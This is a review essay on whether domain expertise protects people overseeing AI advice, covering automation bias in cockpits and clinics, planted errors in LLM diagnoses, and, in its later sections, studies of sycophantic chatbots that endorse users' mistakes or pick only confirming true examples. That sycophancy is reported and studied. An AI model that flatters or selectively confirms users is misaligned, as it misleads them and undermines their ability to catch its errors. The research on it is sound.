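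*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that expertise helps when the task resembles the expert's own work. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four had domain experts doing a task that fitted their work, and studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, so the experts may have done better because they cared about the answer.

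### Feeling accountable

Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots to make them care more, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more often and make fewer errors. This comparison was post hoc, so conscientious pilots may simply have been more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

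Similarly, those of Skitka's students who felt more able to off-load responsibility onto the aid tended to follow more false directives (a correlation of 0.66). In another experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced automation bias by holding participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Perhaps accountability helped these participants and not the pilots because pilots already have a professional responsibility that an experimenter can't add much to.

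### Knowing where a tool fails

Air traffic controllers also struggle with an unreliable aid. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and found the work less demanding when the tool worked, but when it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

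Air traffic controllers work safely with imperfect tools every day. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of air traffic control in Britain, attributes this to their knowing where each tool is dependable and having workarounds for when it fails. Controllers can gain this expertise through years of practice, but not in a short simulator session, and it depends on the tool failing in familiar ways. They have had little chance to learn how AI agents fail. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that adopting such agents is still a matter for research.

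Long experience with a tool that rarely fails may make operators less likely to notice when it does fail. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false GPS data. In one scenario, the false course led towards the wrong airport while the moving map still showed the aircraft's true position, so comparing two screens would have revealed the problem. Durieux and colleagues suggest that pilots with more flight experience may be better at noticing the attack. But the most advanced students also had the most confidence in GPS, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Professional pilots in an earlier study were even more confident, averaging 5.59 out of 6, compared with 4.78 among the students. A pilot who has seen GPS work for thousands of hours has good reason to trust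 it, and therefore less reason to compare the screens.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of aircraft, relates to reliance on AI. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to judge whether each pictured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the recommendation as coming from either an AI or a human analyst.

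Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining quiz answers, familiarity with AI and experience of using it. They expected people with a little knowledge to rely on AI most. To allow for a curve, they included the score (B) and its square in their model of how often people switched answers after AI advice:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The constant here stands for everything else in the model. The curve peaks where B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Predicted switching rises from 20% for people with no AI background to 25% at the peak, then falls to 16%.

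The fall is less certain than the rise. The 16% figure is for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the same equation gives about 19%, barely below the figure for people with no background. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so there is little evidence about people who understand AI well. The unadjusted switching rate also peaked at a lower score, near the average of 0.23.

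The model also doesn't separate people who accepted a correction from people who abandoned a right answer, so switching isn't the same as error. The closest thing to a measure of domain expertise is each participant's score on five practice pictures. People who got none right changed their answers after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The difference could reflect resistance to bad advice, but skilled people also have fewer wrong answers to correct. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, hardly better than tossing a coin, so most participants were in a poor position to oversee anyone's identifications.

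Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and education. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after statistical adjustment. This difference is more impressive because the cadets probably started with more right answers, and so had more opportunities to switch to a wrong one.

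Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would suggest that the professionals were not just more stubborn than the public, but this figure is doubtful. Each member of the public had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the public should have had about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total. The comparison uses 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

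The cadets' response to the adviser's description is better evidence that they were selective. They switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

It is unclear why the cadets were more resistant. Neither practice score nor AI background significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the model accounted for cadet status. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, close to the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where reliance should be highest, although the later study weighted the index differently. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets all attended one American academy and were mostly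 men, while the public sample covered nine countries and was mostly women.

### From warnings to arguments

Some newer cockpit studies involve advice closer to what an AI assistant gives. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to go when a flight couldn't reach its destination. Some had an imperfect AI that recommended an airport, some had continuous support from a table that kept the relevant information up to date, and others had both or neither. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations did, with similar decision times. Because all the pilots were professionals, this result concerns the form of help rather than the level of expertise. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested cockpit guidance from a language model on eight pilots, but it compared novices with experts only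 through interviews.

The reluctance to check almost certainly carries over from cockpits to the use of AI assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In the simulators, checking only meant looking at another part of the display, and people still didn't look or ignored what they saw. Checking an assistant's claim may mean finding a paper or reading a contract, and there may be no equivalent of a gauge that is always right.

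However, an expert can check more in an AI assistant's written answer than in a cockpit warning. Nothing in a false fire message itself would look implausible to an expert. The contrary evidence is on the other instruments, and a student can read the gauges in Skitka's study about as well as a captain can. A written argument may contain an impossible dose or a misread statute, which a specialist could notice without looking anything up. The simulator studies may therefore understate how much domain expertise helps. But they also leave out two difficulties, because an assistant, unlike a warning light, can give reasons for a wrong answer and adjust it to suit what the user already believes.

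## Do doctors catch the errors in a language model's written advice?

When researchers planted errors in a language model's written advice, doctors and nurses missed many of them, probably close to half in the two studies that allow an estimate. Their expertise may still have helped, because novices might have missed far more, but most of these trials had no novice group for comparison.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

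In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written case descriptions, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations, and the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

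Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. Their rubric covered the accuracy of the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the quality of the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

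These averages cover all six vignettes, so they understate the effect of the flawed advice, which appeared in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the group given flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the physicians who didn't consult it did as well as those given error-free advice, the ones who did were right about half the time when it was wrong. This estimate is rough because the physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have been the less certain ones.

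ChatGPT did not cause all of the wrong diagnoses. Every physician in the trial had access to it, so the trial did not measure how well they would have done alone. Good advice could have helped physicians in one group make diagnoses they would otherwise have missed, while physicians in the other group did not get that help. The difference between the groups includes this benefit.

Another trial that Sánchez describes, by Goh and colleagues, suggests that such rescues may be uncommon. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on complex vignettes, compared with 74% for those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice helped Qazi's physicians equally little, most of the difference between the groups came from the planted errors. But Goh's result also suggests that doctors pass over good written advice, so they may sometimes reject bad advice without seeing what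 is wrong with it.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.

### Wrong labels and the evidence against them

A physician needed medical knowledge to spot the errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made the errors detectable from the results on the screen. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who said they were practising doctors. One experiment used the answers of 105 doctors with an average of 13 years' experience, and another used the answers of 118 with an average of 11 years.

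Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug had the same effect in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

In the second experiment, patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero for all of them. The doctors rated it 67.6 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, and gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second. The table shows roughly what an average doctor would have seen, calculated from those figures.

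| AI's label | Patients given the drug | Of whom recovered | Patients not given it | Of whom recovered | Doctors' rating of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 67.6 |
| Less sensitive | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 47.2 |

To see that the drug was useless, a doctor had to compare the recovery *rates* of treated and untreated patients. About 16 treated patients recovered in the group the AI had labelled "highly sensitive" and eight in the other group, so a doctor who counted only these recoveries would have concluded that the drug worked, and that it worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients. The counts differed because doctors who believed the label gave the drug to more of those patients. This also left few of them untreated, which made it harder to notice that they recovered just as often without the drug.

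Psychologists call it an illusion of causality when people believe that a useless treatment works. Vinas and colleagues explain that this illusion is most likely when both treatment and recovery are common. Consistent with this, doctors who gave more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective, particularly for the "less sensitive" patients (a correlation of 0.57), though doctors who already believed in the drug may have given more of it.

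In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for everyone, so the right rating was 50 for both groups. Doctors rated it at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The accuracy of the 51 was probably luck, since doctors gave a similar rating to a useless drug in the second experiment. Doctors withheld the working drug from 44% of the "less sensitive" patients, or about 13 of 30. At the stated recovery rates, that would mean six or seven fewer recoveries, compared with fewer than two in the other group.

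Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, although they hadn't described those labels as coming from an AI. This is some evidence that a medical qualification doesn't prevent this mistake. But the disease was invented, so the doctors had no relevant medical knowledge. The task tested how well they could learn from a series of outcomes, and Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better. The instructions didn't mention whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors who assumed that it had passed proper tests had some reason to trust it more than the evidence from a few dozen patients.

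### Nurses who trusted wrong advice less but often accepted it

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation written by GPT-4, of which 11 were deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. Then they learned whether it was correct.

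Ratings averaged about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after statistical adjustment. But participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 16% of the right ones. The lower average rating doesn't show that participants sensed errors in the advice they accepted. The average would also be lower if they fully believed half of the wrong recommendations and recognized the other half as wrong.

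Participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.0, which means they had a moderate ability to tell the two apart. They were also somewhat too willing to accept advice. Slightly more than half of the advice was wrong, and the scoring gave equal points for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so they should have leaned towards rejection. But at the same d′, the ideal threshold for rejecting advice would have raised their share of correct decisions only from about 66% to 69%.

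Experience may have improved this ability. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in ratings between right and wrong recommendations was 0.7 points larger among participants with more than ten years of experience. The difference was smaller on vignettes that participants found difficult. Choudhury and colleagues treat both findings as ideas for further research. A larger difference in ratings also doesn't necessarily mean that the experienced participants rejected more errors. Participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their credentials, and nurses don't normally make the kind of diagnosis the vignettes involved.

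### Does fluent prose mislead more than a bare label?

Language models explain their answers in confident prose, whether or not the answers are right. Sánchez calls it plausible that this makes people more likely to accept errors. Direct tests, which Sánchez did not find, suggest that the effect depends on the reader.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases, each with five possible drugs. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be correct, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. Some saw only a recommendation, while others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. GPT-4o was correct about 73% of the time.

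In a larger experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people with no medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI got ten of the 12 right. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence, some also saw an explanation written by a language model, and others saw a heatmap or similar images instead of the written explanation.

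The table shows how much accuracy changed when the AI's answer came with a written explanation rather than alone. For the students, accuracy means the share of points they gave to the right drug in their final allocation.

| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students, all | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Students whose first choice was right | +0.6 | −14.4 |
| Students whose first choice was wrong | +13.9 | −1.3 |
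| Members of the public | +4.8 | −6.5 |

Fluent text misled both groups more than a bare answer did. It did the most harm to students who were right to begin with, because they could switch from a right answer to a wrong one. More capable students were therefore no safer. Khanna and colleagues found that students who were competent but appropriately unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with an explanation.

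Most students did badly even without an explanation. When GPT-4o recommended the wrong drug and gave no reasons, students put only 14.3% of their points on the right one, and adding an explanation reduced this to 9.4%. Students did somewhat better when the advice gave no reasons but included percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. They then put 18.2% of their points on the right drug. Adding an explanation removed most of that gain, perhaps because a persuasive case for the drug with the higher percentage made the stated doubt easy to forget.

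Explanations also make people more confident. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 junior medical students exam questions with a correct explanation, a misleading one or none. Solan's *Study* (2026), a news report on the trial, gives their accuracy as 23%, 9% and 21% respectively. Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students without an explanation may have been doing little better than guessing, so they may have known too little to resist a bad argument. No group saw an answer without reasons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the suggested answer.

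Physicians seem to respond differently to wrong AI advice. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and found that wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, with or without a written explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

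This account is reasonable, but the result supports it less than it appears to. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could hardly have lowered that figure much, even if they had followed all of it.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so this is one of the few studies that compare levels of training on the same written advice. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. This definition also fits someone who ignores the AI but doesn't know enough to answer correctly when the AI is wrong. Students probably defer more than physicians, but part of the difference may be lack of knowledge. Physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, with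 the deferential share rising by 19 percentage points.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with either no AI advice or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw GPT-4's standard output, and 12.2 points more often than those without AI. The longest output, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did not significantly improve accuracy compared with working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. That would fit Xu's account, since these radiologists averaged more than 13 years of medical experience and could check each step.

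However, the step-by-step advice was also more accurate. It reached the right diagnosis in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for the standard output, so a radiologist who copied every answer without checking would have scored five percentage points higher with it. The standard output also averaged 63 words and could include a brief explanation, so the experiment compared different styles of prose rather than prose with a bare label.

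## What changes when the AI agrees with the overseer's own mistake?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers did not tailor the wrong advice to each overseer's beliefs. An overseer who knew the right answer would see the AI give a different one, which was a reason to look again. A sycophantic error gives no such cue, because it repeats what the overseer already thinks. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study usually kept their right answers when the AI contradicted them, but that resistance does not help against a sycophantic error, because the overseer already has the wrong answer.

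Domain expertise should still help, because people who know more have fewer mistaken beliefs for an AI to endorse. It is less clear whether expertise helps them notice when an endorsement is worthless.

### When the overseer and the AI are both wrong

Medical researchers call it "false confirmation" when a wrong AI agrees with a clinician's wrong decision. *AI and XAI second opinion* says these errors seem very hard to detect. In a doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes them from "false conflict" errors, in which a wrong AI leads a clinician to abandon a correct answer.

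One skin cancer experiment produced both situations. In it, 109 clinicians judged whether lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI that explained its reasoning. In a reply to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted how often the clinicians changed their minds. The table gives their counts for the cases the AI got wrong.

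| Clinicians | Right alone: kept the right answer | Wrong alone: corrected themselves | Both wrong, as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 109 | 82 of 146 (56%) | 19 of 150 (13%) | 10% |
| 15 best | 14 of 26 (54%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 6% |
| 20 worst | 18 of 24 (75%) | 4 of 41 (10%) | 15% |

Clinicians caught more than half of the AI's errors when they had been right themselves, but only 13% when they had made the same error. Some of those 13% may have been corrected by chance, since clinicians also changed 7% of their diagnoses when they and the AI had both been right. The best clinicians shared fewer mistakes with the AI than the worst did, but they were no more likely to correct the ones they shared.

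The best group's figure rests on 13 cases. Wies and colleagues ranked clinicians by their accuracy in the same study, so the best were bound to have fewer mistakes for the AI to share. The AI didn't know the clinicians' diagnoses, so it agreed with them only by coincidence and contradicted many of their mistakes. This led the worst clinicians to correct 52 diagnoses and the best to correct seven. A fully sycophantic AI would have endorsed all of those mistakes.

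Agreement also seems to make experts more confident in their errors. In an earlier paper on the tumour-cell task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) compared wrong estimates that the AI's advice roughly matched with wrong estimates that it didn't. The pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years of experience, rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when the AI's error resembled their own and 3.24 when its advice was further away. They also gave the matching advice more weight, though this result is less certain because it is hard to tell which of two close estimates influenced the final answer. Rosbach and colleagues also summarise a study of ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed. These cases made up two thirds of all errors in that study.

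### How much confidence should agreement add?

You can reasonably become more confident when an independent source agrees with you, but agreement can mislead you when the source only appears to be independent.

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question, and a novice 60%. Both consult an AI that always agrees with them, but both treat it as an independent source that is right 85% of the time. Such a source would agree with 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. If *p* is the chance that the person was right before asking, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

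P(right, given agreement) = 0.85*p* ÷ [0.85*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)]

For the expert this is 0.765 ÷ 0.780, or 98%, and for the novice it is 0.51 ÷ 0.57, or 89%. Their accuracy hasn't changed, because the AI would have agreed whatever they said.

| In 100 answers | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Actual errors | 10 | 40 |
| Errors they expect after the AI agrees | 2 | 11 |
| Errors an independent AI would have contradicted | 8.5 | 34 |

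The novice ends up overconfident by 29 percentage points, and the expert by eight. But the expert makes about five times as many errors as they expect, compared with just under four times for the novice.

The effect on oversight depends on how confident people need to be before they stop checking. If an expert and a novice both check any answer they are less than 95% sure of, the AI's agreement stops the expert from checking, while the novice keeps checking. If the threshold is 85%, the expert would not have checked even without the AI's agreement, and only the novice stops because of it. So in work with strict standards, empty agreement could change an expert's behaviour more than a novice's, although the novice still has more errors to miss.

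### Confirming a mistake with true statements

An AI can confirm a mistake without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that the AI chooses its evidence to suit them. The user has some data, d₀, and tells the AI a hypothesis, h\*, chosen in proportion to how probable each hypothesis is given those data. An impartial AI would reply with a fresh example from the real world. A sycophantic AI replies with d₁, an example of what the world would produce if h\* were true. The user treats d₁ as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. Averaging over every hypothesis the user might have chosen and every example the AI might then have given,

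average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

The conversation would bring a large group of such users no closer to the truth. Yet each user sees one example after another that fits h\* and grows more certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another example. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

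| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths found that the ordinary chatbot misled people about as much as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The damage therefore seems to have come from the choice of examples rather than from flattery. One reason for caution is that 16.1% of the random-examples group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

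Nobody is an expert in a made-up number rule, so the experiment shows how people reason when they have only the AI's examples. In a real subject, an expert may already know the counterexample that the AI left out. Recalling it is a different skill from spotting a false statement, and is closer to avoiding an omission error.

Knowing that an AI may be sycophantic helps, but perhaps not enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who began undecided between a true claim and a false one, then talked to a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. When the chatbot always validated users and they didn't suspect it, about half became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

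Simulated users who allowed for sycophancy and estimated its rate from the chatbot's replies made this mistake much less often. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still made it more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to detect. A chatbot that could only select true facts misled these users more than one that could invent facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

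In this model, a stronger initial belief in the true claim is the closest equivalent to domain expertise. Chandra and colleagues report that it lowered the rate of confident error in every condition, but that sycophancy still raised the rate.

### Students debugging with a sycophantic chatbot

The best evidence of how sycophancy affects people's work comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025). In the study, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two programs, one that predicted incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, such as failing to put the input data on a common scale. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for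 the other.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the solutions, read each question and listed the student's likely misconceptions. The less sycophantic chatbot received no further instructions and tended to correct these misconceptions, while the other was told to go along with them. When a question contained no misconception, the two chatbots were similarly accurate.

Bo and colleagues used a standard accuracy score to measure how much of the gap between the broken program and a fully repaired one each student closed. Students closed an average of 49% of the gap with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied so widely that some students must have made their programs worse.

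Students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots, and relied on the answers to a similar extent. But harmful over-reliance, such as adding code that addressed the wrong problem, made up 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one. The less sycophantic chatbot also weakened students' wrong beliefs, as measured by quizzes before and after the task, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect on them.

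Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) described no difference related to sycophancy. Twelve had noticed no difference, and five had noticed something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some blamed themselves, and one thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the questions hadn't been open-ended. Students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. But they gave the less sycophantic chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and felt that they had improved the program more with it.

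People are much better at recognising sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants used a questionnaire designed to measure it and rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Those conversations were about personal and moral matters, whereas Bo's students were busy with a technical problem and had no reason to think that the chatbots differed.

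Bo and colleagues found that students' familiarity with the subject didn't predict whether they noticed the sycophancy. One student thought knowledge did help, remarking that it is easy to identify wrong information "if you are well-versed in the field". The null result is weak evidence against this view, because none of the students was an expert and only seven noticed anything relevant. Experience with AI seems to have offered some protection, as Bo and colleagues estimate that sycophancy harmed the accuracy of beliefs much less among students who used chatbots heavily.

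Sycophancy probably makes less difference in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. Few chatbots have a second model pointing out the user's misconceptions, and Bo and colleagues encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to endorse. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

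### Agreement, trust and conviction

Bo's students could test whether their program worked, but personal disputes usually have no such test, and people who are told they are right tend to believe it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI's response to someone else's conflict and answered as if they were that person. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

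People who got a sycophantic response rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and about one point in the real ones. They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. They also trusted the AI more, rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again.

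However, the live experiment had no neutral AI for comparison. Cheng and colleagues told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people losing conviction when an AI criticised them. Because the effects held after adjustment for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible. But they didn't test people with relevant expertise, and it is hard to say who would count as an expert on a quarrel between flatmates.

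A newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), did include an ordinary chatbot. About 400 people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. In separate tests, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

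The raters didn't knowingly reward errors, since they never saw those test results and the policy questions had no settled answers. But their ratings would have been a poor guide to which version to rely on, and companies that train models on such ratings can end up teaching them to agree. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual didn't significantly increase approval, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions.

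The strongest contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision problems, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but people who had started on opposite sides still ended up closer together than those who had no AI. Where a problem had a correct answer, the AI made people slightly more accurate. An AI instructed to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence, but it didn't leave people further apart than having no AI did.

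Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. If the AI in the earlier example copied the overseer's answer half the time and otherwise judged independently, and both overseers knew this, its agreement would raise the expert's confidence only to 94% and the novice's to 71%, and both figures would be correct. Frequent AI users in the experiment also moved further from their initial leanings, as they would if they had learned how much to discount. But a leaning is easier to give up than a diagnosis a professional has already made, and people can discount correctly only if they know roughly how often the AI flatters them.

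### Does deference help experts and harm novices?

*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues that the same deference serves experts well but novices badly. People refine an AI's work over several rounds of requests. An expert mostly asks for improvements, so the work gets steadily better as the AI complies. When a novice asks for the wrong change, the AI makes it, and the novice bases the next request on the result. One of Bo's students did this, spending several rounds trying to fix irrelevant code that the sycophantic chatbot had supplied to support a mistaken theory. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

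The argument is plausible, but An bases it on existing research and informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and acknowledges not having tested it experimentally. For novices to end up worse off, most of their requests must also be wrong, or their early errors must spoil what follows. If 90% of an expert's requests and 60% of a novice's are right, ten rounds give the expert nine improvements and one new error, and the novice six improvements and four new errors, so the novice still gains, but less than the expert.

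A deferential AI also doesn't challenge the expert's one bad request in ten, and models may endorse experts' mistakes more readily than novices'. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), language models acting as clinicians faced simulated patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. The models adopted the patient's belief 32.1% of the time when it was close to the correct diagnosis, compared with 23.2% overall. Experts' mistakes are probably close to the right answer more often than novices' are. But even if an AI endorsed all ten of the expert's errors in the earlier example and only half of the novice's 40, the novice would still have twice as many endorsed errors.

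In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, the neuroscience writer Tim Requarth (2026) takes the opposite view from An. He accepts that a specialist can recognise a bad suggestion, but argues that this is different from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A scientist might reject every comment an AI makes on a grant proposal and still come away thinking about the questions it raised. Requarth cites an experiment in which a manipulated asking price influenced estate agents' valuations just as much as students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it. In another experiment, from 1997, people enjoyed a computer's praise and thought better of their own performance even though they had been told the praise was meaningless.

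This evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Requarth's essay. Nobody was flattering the professional estate agents, and the 1997 experiment on flattery didn't test expertise. Requarth concedes that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field, and that scientists may be more resistant than most people.

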